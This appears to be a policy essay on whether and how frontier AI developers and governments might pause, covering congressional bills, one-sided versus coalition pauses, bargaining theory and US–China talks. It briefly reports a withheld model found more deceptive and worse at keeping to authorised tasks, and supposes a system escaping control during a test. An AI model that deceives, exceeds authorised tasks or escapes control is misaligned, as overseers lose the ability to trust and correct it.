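By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of their SAFE AI Act two weeks earlier and followed it with a discussion draft. The third proposal is a revision of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

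| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | No binding federal safety standards |
| Explicit power to limit capability growth | No | Yes | No |

MONITOR would give the government strong control over releases, but a company could keep an unapproved model and use it to build the next one. SAFE AI would cover that case because it would require tests before internal use as well. It would also let the regulator require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used in development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

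SAFE AI comes nearest to a binding form of pacing among the commitments considered here. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company would pay for some of the harm its racing caused.

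None of this binds anyone yet. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Even if Congress passed SAFE AI in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but the regulator would use it against a particular dangerous model, so a general slowdown would have to wait for the other measures. Meanwhile, companies might rush to get ahead before the limits took effect.

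An American law also leaves out developers that Congress cannot regulate. Suppose five of the six developers in the earlier examples are American and must pause by law, while the sixth is abroad and races. If every pause adds some safety, the five get 5 each, compared with 0 if everyone races, and the outsider gets 15. If a single racer is enough to endanger everyone, the five each lose 10 by pausing and gain no safety. The case for binding only the American companies therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from them, and on whether they can finish the needed safety work before the sixth developer reaches the frontier.

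## Whether one company, or a few leaders, should stop first

Until a law makes American companies slow down together, any company that wants a pause has to decide whether to go first. It could stop alone indefinitely, stop alone for a trial period, or wait until the other leading developers will stop with it.

| Option | Who stops | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional one-sided pause | One company | When the company thinks it is safe, whatever its rivals do |
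| Conditional one-sided pause | One company | On a set date, or once rivals are clearly still racing, unless they have joined |
| Leading-coalition pause | The few most advanced companies, together | Before the nearest outsider catches up |

In a conditional one-sided pause, a company gives up some of its lead before it knows whether anyone will follow. This makes it riskier than the conditional commitments in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, where nobody stops until both sides have committed. Some people also doubt that rivals would take such a pause seriously. In an older exchange, David Manheim wrote that a halt by a single company or country "is not credible without assurances". Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, thought this too strong. He considered a voluntary, temporary halt an obviously good idea, though not enough by itself to improve humanity's chances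 much.

### The case for saving the lead

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues against unconditional stopping. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He says its supporters make three demands: a safety-minded company must stop even if its rivals race on, its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if other countries do not.

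Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause that would ideally last for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on ways to raise human intelligence. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published in March 2026, he mocked opponents who assumed that any pause had to be one-sided.

Plan C is Alexander's fallback if the race continues. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together and "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligent system just before the nearest company that does not share their concern would overtake them. Alexander wants them to pause late so that AI on the brink of superintelligence can help with the research. He admits that the plan is dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if the world cannot agree on a pause in time.

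Suppose companies X and Y are safety-minded and company Z is not. X is five months ahead of Z, and Y is four months ahead. If X and Y pause for four months now and all three then advance at the same speed, Z will be level with Y and one month behind X. When AI later reaches the dangerous stage, X and Y will have at most one month to spend on safety, compared with up to five if they keep going until then. If a month of safety work with that later AI achieves as much as three months of work today, those five months equal fifteen months of today's work. Alexander therefore objects to giving up the fallback for what he considers at most a tiny increase in the chance of a worldwide pause.

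The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion. Safety costs money and time, he argues, so a company can afford it only if it has a lead over the trailing companies and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says that his views are independent.)

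But the advice to save a lead suits a coalition better than a single company. First place changes hands so often that a company that waits three years to use its lead may have none left. The American companies' joint lead over Chinese developers has lasted better, and it is longer than most gaps among the American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

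Decker also argues that nobody will ever be certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until it is solved would never end. The companies in Plan C would face the same uncertainty, and they would have to release their system when their lead ran out, whether or not they had good reason to trust it.

The fallback's value depends on how long the safety work takes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown. He does not expect AI assistance to shorten this to a year or two. If he is right, even fifteen months' worth of work would be far too little, so a company that gave up Plan C to improve the chance of a worldwide pause would lose less than Alexander thinks.

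### What one company's exit does to the others

In the example above, suppose X stops for good and Y keeps going. Y is still four months ahead of Z, so the fallback survives, but the safety-minded side has lost one month of its lead and the help of X's researchers. If Y did not care about safety, X's exit would eliminate the fallback, because no leading company would be willing to use up its lead. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest when the company that stops is the only careful one.

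A leader that stops for a month may also lose less than a month of its lead. A follower that gets three fifths of its progress from copying the leader, as in the earlier example, slows sharply if the leader stops and keeps its secrets. Alexander's argument is strongest if followers progress just as fast without a leader to copy.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that stopping need not damage the fallback. He agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a worldwide pause may never come and the world should prepare for that. He also accepts that extreme forms of SURA could make Plan C less likely to work, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help even Plan C on balance. For example, a company that stops and explains why could persuade another leader to take the danger seriously, which would add a member to the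 coalition.

The value of a joint lead over outsiders became clearer in early December 2026, after AI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid switch to newer methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that unexpected new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Defenders had some time to prepare because the companies that found the weaknesses chose to warn people. That supports keeping careful developers ahead of careless ones, but it gives Anthropic no particular reason to stay ahead of OpenAI.

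### A one-sided pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander has attacked the weakest version of stopping first. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if others do not follow.

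A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. That is much easier than writing one definition for several companies, and it disrupts less of the company's other work. Irving proposes that the company offer to adjust the definition over time to make it more compatible with what other companies and governments do.

Irving also disputes that a company would find it easier to promise "we will pause if you do". To keep such a promise, its managers would have to decide whether their rivals had paused, using ambiguous evidence and reasoning about the rivals' incentives. He says companies do not usually act on that kind of evidence.

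His own proposal only partly avoids this problem, because the company still has to decide whether anyone has followed. But if the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused will stay paused by default, whereas one that promised to pause when its rivals did will keep training. A fixed end date makes the decision easier, because the company resumes on that date unless others have clearly joined.

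A company that can resume after stopping needs much less confidence that others will follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. Suppose a worldwide pause would raise the chance to 95%. Anthropic would then need to be more than 57% sure of bringing about such a pause for stopping permanently to improve the odds. Now suppose Anthropic stops briefly and resumes if nobody follows, and the lost ground lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%. It then needs only about a 12% chance that others will follow. Both results depend on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in front, and every developer is inclined to believe this about itself.

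### When a conditional pause pays

The same decision can be worked out in months of lead. Let *c* be the number of months a company loses if it pauses and nobody follows, and let *p* be the probability that the others do follow. Suppose the company values a joint pause as much as 12 extra months of lead, after subtracting any ground it loses before the others join. Its expected gain from pausing is 12*p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so pausing pays when

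*p* > *c*/(12 + *c*).

To justify a pause, the company needs a 14% chance that others will follow when *c* = 2 and a 50% chance when *c* = 12. A pause with no end date becomes harder to justify every month because *c* keeps growing.

The loss *c* is the time the company waits plus the time it needs to get back to full speed. If restarting takes a month, a three-month pause sets the company back four months. A very short pause reduces this loss, but it gives rivals little time to hold board meetings, write their own rules and stop. The next table illustrates this trade-off with invented probabilities that rivals will follow.

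| Pause ends after | Lead lost if nobody follows | Chance needed | Assumed chance | Expected gain, in months of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 14% | 10% | −0.6 |
| 3 months | 4 months | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 7 months | 37% | 40% | 0.6 |

The three-month pause does best here because most rivals that would ever join have joined by then. If rivals joined faster, a shorter pause would be better.

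The calculation also gives every lost month the same weight. For a company three months ahead, losing the fourth month is worse than losing the first, because it puts a rival in front. If falling behind would be as bad for the company as losing another 12 months, a three-month pause puts 16 months' worth of value at risk and requires a 57% chance of being followed. A one-month pause would leave the company ahead and still require only a 14% chance. When rivals are close, a company should therefore prefer a short pause that it can repeat to a single long one.

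### How much lead a pause really costs

The announced length of a pause can be a poor guide to *c*. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, "very substantial". Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he suspects his model slightly understates this effect. If he is roughly right, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead. Its rivals could do the same and lose just as little, but they would also have little reason to see the delay as a serious offer to stop.

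By the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new AI model for capability research matters more. If Anthropic applied the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company can delay automation more by restricting how it uses a finished model than by postponing the start of the next one.

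A pause would also do more harm if AI development were hard to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most short-term progress and depends on momentum. If investors lost confidence, AI would lose its funding and progress would slow to the pace of improvements in computer chips. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She adds that stopping too much would do far less harm than stopping too little.

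They are both discussing a stop across the whole field. A company that stopped alone would have to keep its investors and staff while competitors moved ahead. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to Parekh, so the six-week delay evidently did not panic investors. But Amodei announced several other things in the same essay, and a company can learn little from a delay worth two or three days about how investors would treat a real halt.

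Governments could use conditional pauses too. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate a slowdown, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. For the United States, *c* would be the lead lost to China, and American companies could keep their positions relative to one another if they all stopped together. The American government would still face Irving's problem, since it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether China was determined to race.

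### Whether saving a lead differs from racing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different objection to Plan C. Buterin (2026) points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan's first step is for the safety-minded companies to race and widen their lead as much as possible. Other people want American companies to race so that they can dominate. Their reasons sound much worse than Alexander's, but Buterin concludes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing".

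His moral objection rests on the principle that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A company that races because it trusts itself more than its rivals violates this principle, since its rivals can use the same reasoning. Suppose X and Z each sincerely plan to pause once they are six months ahead of the other. They cannot both get that lead, so they may race until it is too late for either to pause.

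Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause among everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he does not think people should then press the better side to surrender. Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him comparing such pressure to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

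Pace answers with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens builds a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartel members and restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

These comparisons differ on whether the better side creates the danger by taking part. A country can keep nuclear weapons for deterrence without using them, but if a company's frontier system could escape control, building it is dangerous even if the company has good intentions. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careless rival would cause the same danger anyway, while Pace's fit better if a second racer adds to the danger or brings it sooner.

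Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to win a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his second essay on pacing, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts talent and customers and competitors copy its practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this approach works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is leading its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also set a good example from second place.

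Buterin claims that the two plans are the same, and they do look the same from outside if a company widens its lead only by improving its own models faster. But a coalition can also widen its lead over developers outside it by making its models harder to steal or copy, without advancing the frontier. Amodei gives the security of the model's parameters as one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay, which fits a plan to preserve a joint lead. A company that hurried mainly to get ahead of other safety-minded companies would be harder to tell from one that was simply racing. Buterin might still object to a plan that keeps outsiders behind, since he has some sympathy for open-weight developers in China and elsewhere.

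### Why so few decision-makers have not simply agreed

A handful of chief executives could begin a leading-coalition pause, and in principle they have nearly agreed to one. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed to Amodei's September call for a slowdown on the day he made it, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Eleven weeks later, Amodei announced the steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

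The companies could agree so quickly because nobody had to specify what would stop. A rule against large training runs might halt most of one company's research and barely affect another that was between runs. The companies would also have to settle such details without breaking antitrust law, and each would be tempted to keep working while the others paused, as in Barrett's model.

This is a weakness in Alexander's plan as well as an argument for Irving's. Under Plan C, the companies would have to negotiate a joint pause just when a lead seemed most valuable and time was shortest. If they had a joint lead of five months and spent two of them negotiating, only three would remain for safety work. Companies that had already tried short pauses would know which definitions worked and how long restarting took. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it gives the company practice.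 Small one-sided pauses now could therefore make the fallback more likely to succeed, provided they did not use up much of the lead.

### Two withheld models

In 2026 two leading companies each held back a finished model, and what followed gives some idea of how rivals react. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting such flaws. Anthropic thus gave up sales of a model with a considerable lead in at least one ability, but it continued development. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

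The best-known slowdowns of that summer had other causes. Parekh recounts that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's too. OpenAI paused training after the July hacking, but according to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, Altman confirmed the pause only for the model or models involved. The company may have continued training others.

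In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI's competitors continued to release new models. Google's best system gained nine points on the Intelligence Index in October, and Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026), published on 12 November, included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its main news. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven weeks of the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic did postpone its next pretraining run, but Avery Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that it did so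 to improve security and alignment. Amodei did not present the delay as a response to OpenAI.

These events don't show that the chance of being followed is close to zero, because neither company offered to stop developing if its rivals did the same. The models the rivals released that autumn had also been trained earlier. If a competitor had quietly slowed its training in October, the slowdown might not have affected its releases for months.

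A withheld release is also weak evidence to rivals that a company has stopped training, because a company that is still training may have many reasons to withhold a model, such as a failed test or high running costs. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has stopped. Suppose also that a company would withhold its newest model 90% of the time if it had stopped training and 60% of the time if it had not. Seeing the model withheld should then raise the rival's estimate to only 27%. In the assurance game from the second payoff table, a developer needed to be more than 50% sure before it would pause.

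An announced training delay is better evidence, but not conclusive. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Somebody replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, given how publicly Amodei had described the delay. That may be true, but a rival deciding whether to give up its own lead would have to rely on Anthropic's employees to notice the deception and report it in time.

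## Why a follower would accept a pause that keeps it behind

A follower might refuse to stop even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. If each developer freezes its best system, the follower stays in second place and the leader can resume later with its advantage intact. A common ceiling, which lets every developer advance to the same level and no further, would allow the follower to catch up, but that would give the leader a reason to refuse.

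A leading company can sometimes persuade a weaker one to accept a pause by offering it shares or a licence to its technology. If antitrust law allowed the deal, a court would enforce it. Governments have no such court to enforce deals between them, so the problem is hardest between states. In AI, the leading state is the United States and its main follower is China.

### The promise a leader cannot make

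The political scientist James Fearon described the underlying difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, nothing stops it from demanding better terms later. The side that expects to weaken may therefore fight while it can still win, even if its rival sincerely promises restraint.

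Suppose the influence that AI will bring is worth 100 points. If two states race for it, the leader has a 70% chance of winning all of it, the follower has a 30% chance, and each side loses 10 points by racing. Racing is then worth an average of 20 points to the follower and 60 to the leader. Both do better under an agreement not to race that gives the follower between 20 and 40 points and the leader the rest, so the leader promises the follower 30.

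But during the pause, the leader keeps building data centres and doesn't share its best chips. By the end, the follower would have only a 12% chance of winning a new race, worth 2 points after costs. The leader can then offer 2 points instead of 30, and the follower has no better option. The follower expects this, so it races at the start, and both end up with 10 points less than they would have had under the agreement.

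The leader could compensate the follower in advance with something the leader could not take back. This would have to be worth at least 18 points, since the follower gives up 20 and can count on only 2 later. In Fearon's model this does not always work, because one side can give only so much immediately, and if power shifts far enough, even that maximum is too little.

The two states could also prevent the shift by pausing chip deliveries and data centre construction along with training. The follower's chance would then stay at 30%, and its threat to race would still be worth 20 when the pause ended. The leader might object if it expected the pause to weaken its own position instead. For example, a long pause might give China time to build a chip industry that matched America's.

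### Inspections that reveal too much

The more a pause covers, the more the parties have to inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms agreements is that inspections thorough enough to show whether a state is complying may also help an enemy attack it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq also learned about the forces that protected Saddam Hussein's government, and the United States bombed some of those forces in 1998.

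Suppose a state gains 10 points from cheating if nobody notices and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors then need at least a 25% chance of catching it to deter cheating. Inspectors also learn where the state's data centres are and how it defends them. Suppose this reduces its security by one point for every five percentage points of that chance. The state then loses 5 points from inspections strong enough to deter cheating, so it accepts them if the pause is worth 8 points to it and refuses if the pause is worth 4. If undetected cheating is worth 30 points instead of 10, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching it. The state then loses 10 points from inspections and refuses even if the pause is worth 8.

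In AI, both sides have something to hide. The leader has training methods that the follower could copy, and the follower may not want to reveal how far behind it is or which power stations its data centres depend on. American companies might let a neutral organisation's evaluators work inside them, as Amodei proposes, but neither government would readily give a rival's inspectors the same access.

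A device that reported only how much computing a data centre used would reveal less. Coe and Vaynman thought new technology could improve the prospects for arms control in this way. But Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the science of verifying AI agreements is still young and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

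### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also offer the follower technology in return for accepting a pause. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race between two states to make a breakthrough in AI. Neither state knows how far away the breakthrough is. Ordinary discoveries along the way bring immediate benefits, but research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

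Under the agreement, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing.

A follower that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal, if the ordinary discoveries are worth little. If they are worth more, it does research however far behind it is, to have the discoveries themselves. Only a deal can then stop it, and the leader will usually offer one only if the follower might otherwise win.

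In one of the paper's examples, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and losing the race is four times as bad as winning it is good.

| Follower's gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

A follower one discovery behind won't give up the race, because its chance of winning is too good. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries than share them. If losing the race is only as bad as winning is good, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because the follower's threat is too weak. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

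The one exception is when the follower's accidents would do the leader enough harm. The leader then keeps sharing however large the gap becomes, because it wants safety as well as victory.

Sharing technology can sometimes persuade a follower to pause when an offer of cash would fail, for the reason Fearon gave. A leader that pays in cash keeps pulling ahead until the follower is no longer a threat, and then it can stop paying. The follower expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology holds the gap steady, so the follower can still return to the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

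Stafford and Trager compare their agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Security guarantees from allies also helped limit the spread. However, some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

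Only the follower pauses under the agreement, while the leader carries on until it makes the breakthrough. If the leader stopped too, it would make no new discoveries, and sharing its older ones would narrow the gap until it had nothing left to offer. The leader also cannot trade knowledge for a pause if the follower can get that knowledge anyway, for instance by distilling the leader's models. The follower accepts a period of shared technology followed by defeat, and because the model ends with the breakthrough, it includes no promise about how the winner will treat the follower.

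### Writing the inequality into the treaty

Some agreements openly allow one side less than another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with lower limits for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' instructions and knew it would settle for 60%.

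Japan accepted a smaller fleet because an unlimited race might have left it even further behind. The United States could afford many more ships, and the navy was already taking up nearly a third of Japan's national budget. The Americans and the British also promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, so Japan's fleet would still be strong in the waters it cared about most.

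A similar treaty on AI might let the United States use five units of training compute for every three that China used. Whether China accepted would depend on what it expected without a treaty. If it expected American chip controls to reduce its share to two units for every American five, it would gain from the treaty. If it expected its own factories to bring it level in five years, it would do better to wait.

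The naval treaty capped the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so the powers kept competing in cruisers. A limit on training compute would likewise leave developers free to look for more efficient methods. Many Japanese officers also resented their country's lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits ended two years later. But the treaty had lasted about 14 years, much longer than most of the AI pauses now under discussion.

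### Threatening sabotage

A follower can also protect itself without the leader's agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate them. They could hack its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, also includes threats of sabotage.

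This threat would help with Fearon's problem because it does not depend on the follower's place in the race. In the earlier example, suppose sabotage would get the follower 25 points after allowing for retaliation. If that is still true after the pause, the leader might later cut its offer from 30 points to 25, but could not cut it to 2.

The threat weakens if the leader uses the pause to scatter its data centres or strengthen its cyber defences. The follower would then have a reason to strike before it lost the chance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American lead might look to Beijing like a "closing window" and prompt it to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects.

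Sabotage also makes inspection harder to accept, because a rival given a list of data centres to verify a pause could also use it to choose targets. Both sides would also need to agree on what justifies an attack, since a leader that improved its systems in small steps might never take one large enough to provoke a response. This kind of deterrence is better suited to preventing a sudden bid for dominance than to holding both sides at their present level.

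### Pausing from behind

In the cases so far, the follower has needed some payment or protection before it would stop. Sometimes it might do better to stop without either. If the leader is rushing because it fears the follower, a follower that credibly stops gives the leader time to be careful. The follower gives up a race it would probably have lost anyway and lowers its own risk of dying in a disaster.

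Suppose a rushed race carries a 40% risk of disaster whoever wins, and the risk falls to 10% if the follower stops and the leader slows down. The follower values its own safe victory at 1, the leader's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If the follower races, it has a 5% chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.6 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.315. If it stops, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the leader slows down and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if the leader keeps rushing. Stopping is therefore better if the follower thinks the leader is more than 10% likely to slow down.

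The table shows how the answer changes with the follower's chances and its opinion of the leader.

| Follower's chance of winning | Value it puts on the leader's safe victory | How likely the leader must be to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | More than 10% |
| 5% | 0.1 | More than 90% |
| 30% | 0.5 | More than 60% |
| 30% | 0.1 | Stopping never pays |

The argument needs all of the following to be roughly true:

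- The follower has very little chance of winning, even with a lucky breakthrough.
- Second place is worth little. A weaker system that could still defend the follower's networks would be a reason to keep going.
- The follower would much rather see the leader win safely than risk a disaster.
- The leader can see that the follower has stopped, and would have time to respond if it started again.
- The leader is rushing mainly because of this follower, and would spend the extra time on safety.

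OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether that project was safety-conscious, which is difficult for a company to concede about a rival.

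For China, the last condition is the weakest. The leading American companies are nearly level with one another, so they would keep racing even if every Chinese developer stopped. Similarly, if a company in fourth or fifth place stopped, the leaders would still fear each other. China could do more by offering to stop if the US government made the American companies slow down together, but that commitment is conditional and brings back the problem of trust.

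China would also have to believe that an American victory was tolerable. American efforts to make China's position hopeless might weaken that belief while reducing China's chance of winning. In the table, a follower that has a 5% chance of winning and places a low value on the leader's victory needs to be far more confident that the leader will slow down than a follower that has a 30% chance and trusts the leader.

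### What the September and November summits produced

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

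Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety.

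The clearest result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and later on "major" military operations, a much narrower promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

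None of these arrangements limits how capable either country's AI may become, so China, the follower, can answer a hotline and keep a human in the chain of command without giving up any chance of catching up. The incident channel could still become useful in a later pause. If an American company's system escaped during a test, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that the escape was an accident and not an attack.

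Neither government has shown much interest in a pause. Beijing rejected the slowdown that American companies called for in September, and its foreign ministry described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment, and expect this could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Such signs would make China value a pause more, but would not make American promises easier to believe.

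### Amodei's two aims for China

In Amodei's September plan, companies first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit their speed, and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He thought these and other measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

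Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, quickly pointed to a contradiction, telling the state-run newspaper that Amodei admits global pacing needs China's cooperation while seeking to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States is pursuing technological hegemony. These critics have an interest in the outcome, since Chinese companies want American chips, but they describe the bargaining problem accurately. A pause under continuing export controls fits Fearon's model, in which the weaker side expects to be even weaker when the pause ends.

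The controls make more sense as part of the second step. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. If export controls extend that lead from six months to 18, American companies can slow down for three times as long without asking China for anything. The same controls hinder the third step, because they make China less willing to believe that a global agreement would treat it fairly.

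Supporters of the controls reply that a larger lead improves America's bargaining position. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes both this argument and the one about buying time, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The naval treaty gives the reply some support, since Japan signed when it expected to lose an unlimited race. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a widening gap makes the follower more willing to deal and the leader less willing, so a United States three years ahead might see no need to offer anything.

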